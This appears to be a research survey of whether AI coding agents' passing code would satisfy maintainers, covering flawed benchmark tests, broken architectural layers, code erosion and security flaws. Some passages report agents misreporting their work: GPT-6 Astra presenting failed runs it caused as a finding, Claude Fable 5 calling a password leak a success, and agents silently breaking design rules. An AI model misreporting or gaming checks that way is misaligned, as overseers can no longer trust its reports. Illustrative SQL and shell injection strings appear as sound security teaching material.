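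The data cannot support that conclusion. The square roots of the three errors are 10.0, 10.8 and 11.4 percentage points, so the flat line's predictions were only slightly better. There are only five models, and when the oldest or newest is left out, a sloping line has to predict a point beyond its data, which puts it at a disadvantage even when the true trend is upward. The flat line also beat the step up in late 2024, which the author thinks may well have happened. If it did, the method failed to detect it and is unlikely to detect a smaller improvement.

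METR's choice of models also matters. GPT-5 is the only one from OpenAI, and its poor code quality lowers the later part of the series. Still, nobody had measured acceptance as carefully for any model after Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Tests that reject correct code

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. It checked the 31 failing patches, from 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro suggest that correct code fails the tests more often than that, at least on the tasks that are hardest for models.

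In the Verified audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks. OpenAI reported that 35.5% of the tasks had tests that required a specific implementation detail, such as the function name `get_annotation`. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour the task description didn't mention. In one case, a pull request to SymPy fixed three bugs in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task description covers only one of them, but the hidden tests check all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

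The two findings are compatible. OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 often failed, and a task with a faulty test is much more likely to be among them. The 59.4% with material flaws are about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The result of one in 27 comes from too small a sample to rule out a rate of nearly one in five.

OpenAI used an automated filter to flag 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment. Five engineers also reviewed each task separately. The agent-led review marked 200 tasks as broken, and the engineers marked 249. They differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers gave as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-led review. OpenAI said the agent-led review had probably undercounted.

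The best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones could score at most 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, and on others the model may have guessed the detail that the test required.

A model may also pass because it memorized a required detail during training. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django.

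### When one test is both too strict and too weak

A single test can reject correct code and accept wrong code. Suppose the online shop tested its cancel function like this:

```python
reply = cancel_order(4, {"order_id": 17}, db, payments)
assert reply == "Order 17 cancelled."
```

The test is so strict about wording that it fails a function that cancels the order, refunds the customer and replies "Your order has been cancelled". It checks so little else that a function can pass by doing nothing except returning the expected sentence. Adding more assertions about the order would make the second function fail, but the first would still fail too until someone relaxed the check on the wording.

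In a benchmark score, the two kinds of error partly cancel out. Suppose a benchmark's tests pass 90% of correct patches and 15% of wrong ones. For every 100 tasks, three models of different ability would score as follows:

| Correct patches | Correct patches that pass | Wrong patches that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 | 10.5 | 37.5% |
| 60 | 54 | 6 | 60% |
| 90 | 81 | 1.5 | 82.5% |

The middle model's score is exactly right, even though the tests misjudge 12 of its patches. The weakest model scores too high and the strongest too low, so the measured gap between them is 45 points instead of the true 60. The tests wrongly reject nine of the strongest model's patches and wrongly accept fewer than two, so overly strict tests distort scores more as models improve.

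The cancelling doesn't help a team that uses the patches. A team that relied on the tests alone would still merge six wrong patches out of every 60 from the middle model that passed.

### The newest models

No one appears to have repeated METR's study with 2026 models. The closest substitutes are benchmarks that try to include a maintainer's standards in their grading.

Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the benchmark's tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what they would be willing to merge. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark averages five attempts at each task and gives zero to a run that unfairly looked up the solution online. Claude Opus 5.5's 45.5% on version 2.0 therefore reflects a much tougher standard than a SWE-bench score does. But the maintainers set their criteria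 in advance, and a reviewer of the finished patch might object to something those criteria don't cover. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

Senior SWE-Bench, from the company Snorkel, reports a "tasteful" solve rate and uses a panel of language models as judges. In the July results (Ehrenberg, 2026), Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place at 34.7%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 30.5%. These figures depend on how well the judges' taste matches that of real maintainers.

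Low scores on such benchmarks show that recent models still often fall short of a stricter standard. But these scores can reflect either broken code or working code that a maintainer would refuse, so they do not show whether maintainers would still reject half of the patches that pass.

Epoch AI has graded newer models by hand, though on work that went beyond code. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

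A second round in November included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in that round met the employee standard either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Fable 5.2, although the two have almost the same score on the index.

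Many of the tasks involved work like designing a graphic or drafting a short article, and the models generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Current agents may therefore do better in code review than these averages suggest. But one of the October failures would be familiar to a code reviewer. While running a pilot experiment on other language models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A test that checked only whether the experiment ran to the end would probably have passed.

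The models met the standard on one task, making a basic chart. Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on its first attempt, so Epoch AI removed the task from the evaluation and now partly automates that step in its daily work.

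## How does working code break architectural boundaries?

The maintainers in METR's study rejected some working patches for ignoring the project's standards. Such standards include architectural boundaries, like the online shop's rule that handlers must go through the service layer.

### Layers and the direction of dependencies

Many programs behind websites have layers. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, asked coding agents to use a common arrangement with four of them:

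- Handlers receive requests from the web and send replies.
- Services apply the business rules, such as who may cancel an order.
- Repositories read and write the stored data. (The word has nothing to do with a code repository on GitHub here.)
- Models define the objects the program works with, such as an order or a customer.

The agents were told that each layer may depend only on the layer directly below it. A file depends on another if it imports that file, which means loading its code to use it. So a handler may import a service, and a service may import a repository. A repository may not import a handler, and a handler may not skip the services and import a repository.

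When dependencies run in one direction, a team can redesign its web pages without touching the code that stores orders. Testing is also easier. *Quantitative Analysis of Technical Debt and Pattern Violation* (Slater, 2025) describes a design in which the files that hold the business rules may not import any database code, so developers can test the rules without a database. Slater asked three models to write a book-lending service this way. In one run, Llama 3 8B wrote a `Book` class that imported the database code, so developers would have to set up a database to test a rule about books.

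Llama 3 8B's code broke the import rule in four of five runs, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's in one and GPT-5.1's in none. Claude's violation was a harmless import of Python's `time` module. Five runs per model are too few to estimate a violation rate, and Slater checked the imports but did not test whether the programs worked.

Boundaries also determine where new code belongs. *ContextCov* (2026) gives an example from the code editor VS Code, whose lowest layer is the folder `src/vs/base/`. A general function for tidying file paths belongs there, where every other layer can use it. An agent might instead put it next to the first feature that needs it. The function would work, but layers below that feature couldn't use it without importing from a layer above them.

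### A shortcut with the same output

Suppose the online shop wants a page that shows the month's revenue. The handler should ask the service layer for the figure:

```python
def revenue_page(month):
    return order_service.revenue(month)
```

An agent might read the database instead:

```python
def revenue_page(month):
    return sum(order.total for order in db.orders(month))
```

For now, the service computes the same sum. If the month's orders are for 40, 60 and 100 euros, both versions return 200.

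Later the shop starts to give partial refunds, and a developer changes `order_service.revenue` to subtract them. After a refund of 30 euros, the first version returns 170 and the second still returns 200. The page's test keeps passing if its fixture contains no refunds. The developer had no reason to check the page, because under the shop's rule only the service layer decides how to count revenue. If ten handlers contain this shortcut, she has to find and change all ten as well as the service.

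Architectural erosion is the gradual divergence of a system's actual structure from its intended one. One shortcut does little harm, but an agent that reads existing code for guidance may copy it.

### What the import graph can show

A program can graph every import in a project, with an arrow from each file to the files it imports, and then easily check the graph for forbidden arrows. *ContextCov* separates rules that a program can check this way from rules that need a judgement about what the code is for.

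*Theory of Code Space* (2026) tests whether agents can discover three kinds of architectural rule. One forbids module A from importing module C. Another allows module X to use module Y only through a particular interface. The third requires data to pass through validation before it reaches module W. The import graph shows a breach of the first rule directly and may show a breach of the second. It can't show whether code follows the third, because a file can import the validation code without calling it.

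Checking tools can miss dependencies. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reports that ten tools found an average of 77% of the dependencies in a benchmark's test code. It also reports that projects often define architectural rules but rarely test them.

Data ownership is harder to check than imports. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, had six models build a small task manager in which each service owned its data and could not call another service directly, only announce events on a shared channel. When someone commented on a task, the program had to notify the task's assignee, but the comment service did not know who that was and could not ask the task service. In the best solutions, the router, which receives the web requests, supplied the assignee when it created the comment, but some agents silently broke the rule instead.

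An agent can break the ownership rule without a forbidden import. For example, the router could pass the task service's data store to the comment service as an argument, and the comment service could then write to it. Canedo tested 90 programs written by models ranging from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 down to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each program was run through an import checker, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored how well it followed the rules. The results were only weakly correlated (r = 0.21, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Canedo concludes that each check catches faults the other misses, though an unreliable judge would also produce a low correlation.

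### Design rules from code reviews

Much of what a project expects appears only in its reviewers' comments. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such comments to build SWE-Shield, a benchmark of 495 issues and 1,787 design constraints. The issues come from six projects in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Besides layers, the constraints cover matters such as error handling and the reuse of existing functions, but they exclude simple style rules.

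They built the benchmark in four steps:

1. A language model reads the review comments on past pull requests, six at a time, and extracts suggestions about design.
2. It checks whether the author of the pull request adopted each suggestion.
3. It combines suggestions about the same problem into a constraint, which lists the acceptable solutions and when each one applies.
4. Software links the constraints to issues, and two people check every link. They kept 1,787 of 2,458.

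In one task from Django, the web framework, a database query returned duplicates. An early patch added a call to `distinct()`, which makes the database drop repeated rows. The patch passed every test and the project accepted it. Developers then found that it did not handle duplicates correctly on PostgreSQL, one of the databases Django supports, and removed it. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years. When someone submitted a new pull request, the reviewers compared three solutions and chose `Exists()`, which only checks whether a matching row exists. Yu and colleagues gave the task to Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro. The agent used `distinct()` and passed all of the benchmark's tests.

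The `distinct()` patch is partly a functional failure, since a test on PostgreSQL could have exposed it. The same is true of another Django patch. Reviewers wanted a file-locking function to catch only `BlockingIOError`, which occurs when another program holds the lock, but the agent's patch caught every `OSError`, including disk and permission failures. A test that simulated one of those failures would expose the difference.

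### High pass rates and low compliance

For each patch, three language models label each constraint as satisfied, violated or, if it does not apply, neutral. The verdict is neutral unless at least two models agree on "satisfied" or "violated". A patch is fully compliant if at least one constraint applies to it and it satisfies all those that do.

The results on the Verified part were as follows, as percentages of all tasks:

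| Agent and model | Passed the tests | Fully compliant | Violated a constraint | No constraint applied | Passed and fully compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingxi v1.5, Kimi K2 | 70.3 | 32.6 | 43.4 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.8 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 24.2 | 30.0 |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.0 | 42.8 | 36.2 | 21.0 | 34.6 |

The last column is the joint success rate, and it is less than half of the pass rate for every agent.

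Passing the tests was almost unrelated to compliance. Yu and colleagues measured the association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It was at most 0.12 for any agent, and none of the results was statistically significant. On the Pro part, where all four models used SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 42.7% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 13.4%, but their compliance rates were much closer, at 50.2% and 41.5%.

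### How far to trust these figures

The neutral verdicts make compliance look worse than it was, because patches to which no constraint applied still count against the compliance rate. Excluding them raises compliance on the Verified part from 33–43% to 43–54%.

The published figure for patches that passed the tests but broke a rule, 42% to 45% of tasks, has the same problem because it includes the neutral patches. For Live-SWE-agent, the figure is 42.4% of tasks, and neutral patches make up 21.0% of all tasks. Even if every neutral patch passed the tests, 21.4% of tasks would still have a passing patch that broke a rule, which is about 28% of the agent's passing patches. The same calculation gives at least 27% for the other two agents. So if the judge was right, more than a quarter of the passing patches broke a rule.

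Human experts agreed with the judge in 80.8% of the cases they checked. The judge's errors matter more when a patch has to satisfy several constraints. If a patch obeys three constraints and the judge has a 10% chance of wrongly finding a violation of each, the patch has only a 73% chance (0.9³) of being cleared on all three. The judge may also be too lenient. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) reports that language models are far better at confirming that code follows a design decision than at detecting violations.

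Judging errors are unlikely to explain why test results and compliance show almost no association. If the judge made random errors in 19% of cases, the measured association would be about 40% weaker than the true one. The highest measured value, 0.12, would then correspond to a true value of about 0.19, which is still weak.

A bigger gap is the lack of a human baseline. METR's reviewers also judged human patches and rejected about a third of them. Yu and colleagues noticed that some of the human patches in these benchmarks also violated the constraints, but they did not report how many. The constraints come from reviewers' comments on human drafts, so people presumably violated many of them at first too.

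Yu and colleagues also gave the agents the constraints for each issue and asked them to revise their patches. The share of patches with a violation fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but stayed above 30% for every model. In one case the agent identified the project's existing functions for minimum and maximum values as the ones to reuse, but its revised code still fell back on its own version in some situations. The revisions also broke some working code. GPT-5's pass rate improved slightly, and no other model's improved.

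### When structural rules make the code fail

The agents in SWE-Shield's main experiment were not told about the constraints, whereas Dente and colleagues wrote their structural rules into the prompt and measured how well the resulting programs worked.

Every task used the same interface for a blogging site, with 19 operations such as posting an article or following a user. The agents had to build the server from nothing in one of eight web frameworks. The loosest prompts specified only the framework. Stricter prompts added one, two or three of these requirements: the four layers, a particular database (SQLite or PostgreSQL), and a particular library for accessing it. There were ten combinations for each of the eight frameworks, making 80 tasks.

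The same 291 assertions tested every program from the outside, so they did not depend on how the agent had organised its code. Separate checkers then examined the source code to see whether it used the required layers, database and library. A program that failed a checker scored zero, however many assertions it passed.

Eight of the combinations of agent and model passed more than half of the assertions at the loosest level, but their scores fell by an average of 30 percentage points at the strictest. With the agent OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next fell from 73% to 28%, while MiniMax-M2.5 fell only from 96% to 79%. The other models among the eight were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.5. GPT-5.2 didn't decline steadily, scoring 27% with two extra requirements and 48% with three.

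This drop occurred mostly because more programs failed the tests. Without the structure checkers, the average drop would have been 28 points. In this experiment, at most 0.7% of the programs that passed the tests under structural rules failed a checker, so working code almost never broke a rule that the checkers could detect.

However, the 0.7% covers only the crudest violations, because the checkers could detect little else. The layer checker requires at least three of the four folders and looks for imports from a lower layer to a higher one. It does not flag a handler that skips the services and imports a repository, although the prompt forbids this. The shop's revenue page would pass, and so would a program that imported the required database library but never used it.

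The 30 points also overstate the effect of layering. Dente and colleagues compared tasks that differed in a single requirement and found that layers lowered scores by about 9 points, while PostgreSQL lowered them by 19 and SQLite by 14. A database requirement not only constrains the program's structure but also makes the agent write queries that a simpler program could avoid by keeping its data in memory. Faulty queries and database errors caused nearly half of the logic errors the researchers classified for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

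SWE-Shield and *Constraint decay* found very different violation rates, but they measured different things. Dente and colleagues stated a few rules explicitly and checked new programs for obvious violations. Yu and colleagues judged patches to existing projects against unstated rules, many of which apply only in certain situations. The benchmark SWE-Gate and *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of how agents repair planted rule violations, cover some of the cases between these two.

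### Repeated changes to the same code

Poorly structured code should cause problems when someone has to change it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 36 problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives new requirements and must extend the program it wrote before, without seeing the tests or its earlier conversation. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages add other languages and searches based on the code's structure, so an agent that wrote Python-specific logic everywhere has to rewrite much of it.

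Orlanski and colleagues also use the word "erosion", but for something different from broken boundaries. They measure how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. Each function gets a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, which is roughly the number of branches plus one. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with complexity above 10.

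Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten small functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200. The small ones have a mass of 4 × √25 = 20 each, or 200 together, so erosion is 50%. If the agent adds a feature to the large function, and the function grows to 144 lines with a complexity of 30, its mass becomes 360 and erosion rises to 64%. If the agent instead puts the feature in three more small functions, erosion falls to 43%.

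Erosion rose in 77% of agent runs, compared with 53% of the human Python projects whose histories were examined. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's `main()` function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The model wrote nearly identical blocks of code for seven command-line options instead of a shared function.

The 15 models included Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, several versions of GPT-5 up to GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.6. None completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages, so most of the code did not fully work. The comparison with human projects is also loose, because each stage adds a feature to a young program, whereas a human commit may be a small fix to a mature one.

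Two other prompts produced cleaner code. One listed bad habits to avoid, such as very large functions, and the other told the agent to plan first. With the list of bad habits, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. With either prompt, the code started out better but still got worse at about the same rate, except when GPT-5.4 was given the list of bad habits.

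Erosion only weakly predicted trouble at the next stage. Its correlation was −0.02 with the next stage's pass rate and 0.17 with that stage's cost. The number of lines of code predicted both better. These results give little support to the idea that concentrated complexity soon makes an agent's code fail.

### The same changes in two architectures

*Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (Sagenschneider, October 2026) directly compares two ways of structuring an application. Claude Opus 4.8 made 60 successive changes to a sample application for a veterinary clinic. One version used Spring, a popular Java framework, where the agent could add each new rule to an existing method. The other used OfficeFloor, where each rule becomes a small function that a configuration file connects to the others. Each version had ten runs under each of five sets of working conditions, which ranged from a bare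 request to a second agent that reviewed every change.

Sagenschneider argues that OfficeFloor keeps complexity spread out whatever instructions the agent receives. But OfficeFloor scored worse than Spring on SlopCodeBench's measure of erosion in four of the five conditions. With a bare request, it averaged 0.126, compared with 0.087 for Spring. The difference was larger than the noise only when the second agent reviewed the changes, so the measure does not reliably rank either version above the other.

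Sagenschneider replies that the measure does not account for where the complexity is. A complicated checksum in its own function counts as much as the same code inside a method that every change must touch. When he applied the formula only to the class that handles the requests, OfficeFloor scored 0 and Spring scored 0.204 with a bare request. But OfficeFloor places its rules outside that class by design, so this narrower measure favours it.

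Spring had the better practical results. Each change cost 15 cents less on average and took the model 48 seconds less. A new agent that read the finished code also identified slightly more of the 60 rules in the Spring version. If concentrated code is more expensive to maintain, the extra cost did not appear within 60 changes.

More seriously, in both versions the agent kept breaking older rules as it added new ones that worked. Over the last 12 changes, at least 98% of the new rules passed their own tests in every condition, but the full set of tests so far passed after only 3% to 33% of the changes, depending on the condition. A team that ran only the tests for the newest rule would have missed almost all of these failures.

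Sagenschneider created OfficeFloor, though he reports the results that count against it in detail. The comparison is also limited to one application. The OfficeFloor agent had written instructions to use small functions, while the Spring agent had only a short note about ordinary conventions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the framework from that of the instructions.

### Real projects after they adopt agents

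Outside these experiments, people review code and reorganise it. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 open-source Java projects that had adopted coding agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of using them. The study followed each project for six months before and six months after adoption. Most adopters used Claude Code, and the others mainly used Copilot or Cursor.

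Architectural smells are patterns in the dependency graph that often indicate a poor structure, such as packages that depend on each other in a circle or a single component that connects to too many others. Adoption changed the number of smells by only 1.1%, well within the noise, while the amount of code grew by 12.8%. Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but only because there were more lines.

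This is some evidence against rapid damage, at least in projects where people still control what code is accepted. Code inside functions may fare worse. Larsen and Moghaddam cite an earlier study of 806 projects in which complexity rose by 41% after the projects adopted Cursor.

Six months may also be too short for structural problems to build up. The count consists almost entirely of circular dependencies, which average 333 per project, compared with fewer than 10 for any other smell. A handler that reads the database directly, like the one behind the shop's revenue page, creates no circular dependency and would not add to the count.

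## When does working code make unsafe calls?

Some shortcuts return the right answer but create a vulnerability, an opening for attackers, from the day the code goes live. Others, such as a handler that reads the database directly, do no harm at first but make later changes harder. The examples here are all vulnerabilities in finished code, not unsafe commands that an agent runs while working.

### Right answers from dangerous calls

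Suppose staff at the online shop look up orders by customer name, and an agent writes this function:

```python
def orders_for(name):
    return db.query("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")
```

A test that searches for "Kim" gets Kim's orders and passes. But the database receives the programmer's code and the user's input as a single query, so the input can change what the query does. If someone types `x' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes `customer = 'x' OR '1'='1'`, which is true for every row, so the function returns everyone's orders. A search for "O'Brien" would also have exposed the fault, because the apostrophe ends the name early and causes a syntax error. The safe version passes the name to the database separately from the query.

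The same mistake is possible with commands to the operating system. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, describe a task in which six agents had to rebuild a service that attaches storage to a server with the `mount` command. Without the command's options, the agents' solutions took one of these two forms:

```java
new ProcessBuilder("sh", "-c", "mount " + source + " " + target)
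new ProcessBuilder("mount", source, target)
```

The first version builds one string and gives it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The second passes each path directly to `mount` as a separate argument. With an ordinary path such as `/data`, both have the same effect, and all six solutions passed the 12 functional tests. The hidden security tests used a path that began with `/data; echo`. A shell treats the semicolon as the end of a command, so the first version also ran `echo`. An attacker could replace `echo` with a command that copies or deletes files. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 wrote the first version, and the other four models wrote the second.

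A call can also be unsafe because the program never checks who is making it. The shop's first `cancel_order` function had this fault, and running its test with a different customer number would have exposed it.

Sometimes unsafe code returns the correct value, so checking that value does not reveal the flaw. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a password check that an agent wrote for Django, the web framework. The function correctly refused logins to accounts with no usable password, but it refused them immediately, while logins with unknown usernames took longer. An attacker could time the replies to find out which accounts exist. Only a test that examined the work done before the refusal would catch this.

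### How the Last Secure Code Benchmark works

Wu and colleagues built their benchmark from 150 scenarios, each with a known vulnerability and its fix. Of these, 115 come from publicly reported vulnerabilities. Security experts created the other 35, all Java applications, from flaws in their own companies' code.

Each scenario becomes three tasks of different sizes, for a total of 450. In the smallest tasks, the agent fills in the functions that contained the flaw (a median of 94 lines of code). In the medium-sized tasks, it rewrites whole files (480 lines), and in the largest, it rebuilds much more of the project's source code (2,480 lines). The task descriptions cover only what the code should do and never mention security.

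Two hidden test suites grade the result. The functional suite averages about 11 tests, and the security suite averages about seven, which attack the running program. Wu and colleagues kept a task only if the original flawed code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed both. They also pasted the text of each fix into the flawed code as comments and dropped the task if that code then passed the security tests.

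Each agent had one attempt per task, with no internet access. The results, in percent, were:

| Model | Tasks that passed the functional tests | Tasks that passed both suites | Share of working solutions that were secure | Scenarios solved securely at all three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1 | 24.7 | 27.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 8.0 |
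| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 | 21.3 | 24.5 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 6.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 2.0 |

Even the best model, Claude Fable 5, produced 297 solutions that worked but were open to attack, and only 113 that worked and were secure. A model's functional pass rate was a poor predictor of how secure its code was. Kimi-K3 had the highest functional pass rate but the lowest rate of solutions that were both working and secure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed far more functional tests than GLM-5.3, but the two models had the same share of secure solutions among those that worked.

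The true rates may be lower still. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* that an attack can prove that code is vulnerable but not that it is safe.

Task size had no consistent effect on the joint success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 20.0% on the smallest tasks to 30.7% on the largest. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to recreate the flawed original, while one starting from scratch can choose a safer design. They describe the joint rate as flat or rising for every model, but in their figures it fell for three of the six, most clearly for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 22.7% to 16.0%.

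### Policies that the specification leaves out

The type of weakness mattered much more than the model. These are the joint success rates for all six models together:

| Type of weakness | Passed both suites |
|---|---|
| Memory safety, such as reading past the end of a list | 34.3% |
| File paths and uploads | 24.3% |
| Injection, where user text changes a query, command or page | 23.9% |
| Loading objects from untrusted data | 19.0% |
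| Access control | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | 14.6% |
| Requests that an attacker makes the server send (server-side request forgery) | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 0.7% |

The last two figures correspond to 3 of 126 attempts and 1 of 144.

Wu and colleagues attribute the order to how much of the defence is visible in the code. One memory-safety task required a loop that follows references from one image to another. A careful programmer checks that the list of references isn't empty before reading its first item, even when security isn't a concern. Five of the six models included this check. GPT-5.6 Sol left it out, as the original flawed code had, and its program crashed on malformed images.

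For tasks at the bottom of the table, secure code has to enforce a policy that the specification never states. One task came from LocalAI, a program that runs AI models and loads files from addresses that users supply. The agents had to support addresses that point to files on the server's own disk. All six wrote code that would read any such file, including the system's list of user accounts. The real fix adds a single check that the file is inside the models folder.

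In another task, the agents had to define two settings, a key and its password, for a tool called syft. The specification did not cover how the settings should appear when the tool prints its configuration. All six models copied the style of the neighbouring settings, so the tool printed the password, even in reports that its users publish. Claude Fable 5 checked that both settings appeared in the output and reported this as a success.

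These agents did not disobey an instruction, because reviewers had rewritten the specifications so that both the flawed and the fixed code would satisfy every sentence. The agents also could not ask for clarification, because Wu and colleagues had switched off the agents' interactive tools. Responsibility therefore depends on what a competent programmer could have worked out without asking.

The agent is at fault in the case of the `mount` command, because nobody needs to specify that a file path must not run commands. The password case is similar, although Wu and colleagues group it with policies that aren't visible in the code. The setting was called a password, and there is hardly ever a good reason to publish one. LocalAI is harder because both the agent and the specification are at fault. An agent should realise that strangers must not be able to read whatever files they like, and that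 it needs to know which folders are allowed. Only the project's owner can decide that, and the specification didn't include it.

An agent that guesses at a security policy may break the program by making the policy too strict. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a task to list a folder's contents. One solution refused every path that started from the root of the disk. It passed the security test but failed the functional one, because the task allowed such paths.

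Asking for secure code prevented many of the other failures. Wu and colleagues reran four models with one extra sentence making that request. The joint success rate rose by 21.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 46.2%, by 15.6 points for Qwen3.8-Max, and by 16.9 points for GLM-5.3, with little change in how often the code worked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1 points. Success rates for information exposure and server-side request forgery remained among the lowest, since a general request for security does not specify which data to withhold or which addresses to refuse.

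### Why other studies report different rates

Vibe coding means describing what software should do and accepting the code with little review. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, first posted in December 2025, introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from 100 Python projects. For each task, Zhao and colleagues took the version of the project just before a vulnerability was fixed, removed the flawed feature, and asked agents to write it again.

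SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure for only 11.8% of the tasks. So 79.3% of its working solutions were vulnerable, even though the prompt included a general reminder to follow good security practice. SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro wrote working and secure code for slightly more tasks, 12.9%, but produced far fewer working solutions overall. Telling Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of weakness to avoid raised its rate of working and secure solutions only to 15.1%.

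Five engineers reviewed the security tests for 200 candidate tasks to find any that were too strict. 6.5% of the tests depended on details of the original developer's fix, and another 44% might reject some unusual but secure solutions. The engineers revised these tests, and 186 tasks remained.

*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) goes further back in each project's history, to when a person first introduced the flaw. An agent receives the code as it stood then and a description of the change the person was making. All 105 tasks are in C or C++ and concern memory safety.

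Chen and colleagues also looked for new flaws, which an attack written for an old vulnerability cannot detect. They used Semgrep, a program that scans source code for risky patterns, and sorted patches into four groups: incorrect, correct but vulnerable to the old attack, correct but suspicious because of a new warning, and correct and secure. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote correct patches for 46.7% of the tasks and correct and secure patches for 23.8%.

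When Chen and colleagues checked 120 flagged pieces of code by hand, 11.4% were vulnerable, 39.0% were risky under certain conditions, and 49.6% were harmless. These false alarms had little effect on the overall results because only 4.9% of all patches were in the suspicious group.

| Study | Tasks | Model | Working solutions that failed the security check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Features in Python projects | Claude 4 Sonnet | 79% |
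| Wu and colleagues | Seven languages, three task sizes | Claude Fable 5 | 72% |
| Chen and colleagues | Memory safety in C and C++ | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% |
| Al Mamun and Uddin | Single short functions | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4% |

Much of the variation probably comes from the tasks. Agents avoid memory-safety weaknesses more often than any other type. On the memory-safety tasks in the Last Secure Code Benchmark, 44% of working solutions were secure, close to the 51% that Chen and colleagues found with an older model. SusVibes covers 79 types of weakness, many of which involve access rules or the handling of web requests. The models differ too, so the table can't show how much each factor matters.

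The last row comes from CWEval, a set of 119 short exercises. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote working code for 84.7% of the exercises and code that was both working and secure for 81.2%. A recent model's working code can therefore look almost entirely safe or mostly unsafe, depending on the tasks.

None of these figures is a rate for ordinary code. The tasks in the first three studies come from features that a programmer once got wrong, and Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases when they chose theirs from public reports. Nobody has measured what proportion of all working changes are vulnerable, but if one change in 20 involves a feature like this, agents get 72% of those wrong, and all other changes are harmless, the proportion would be only 3.6%.

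The studies also don't show that agents are less careful than people. The original human code would score zero on the Last Secure Code Benchmark, because every scenario starts from a human mistake. Some of the models' mistakes may be copies of human ones. The security experts examined 120 failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's published code from memory, along with its vulnerability.

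### Copying flaws from nearby code

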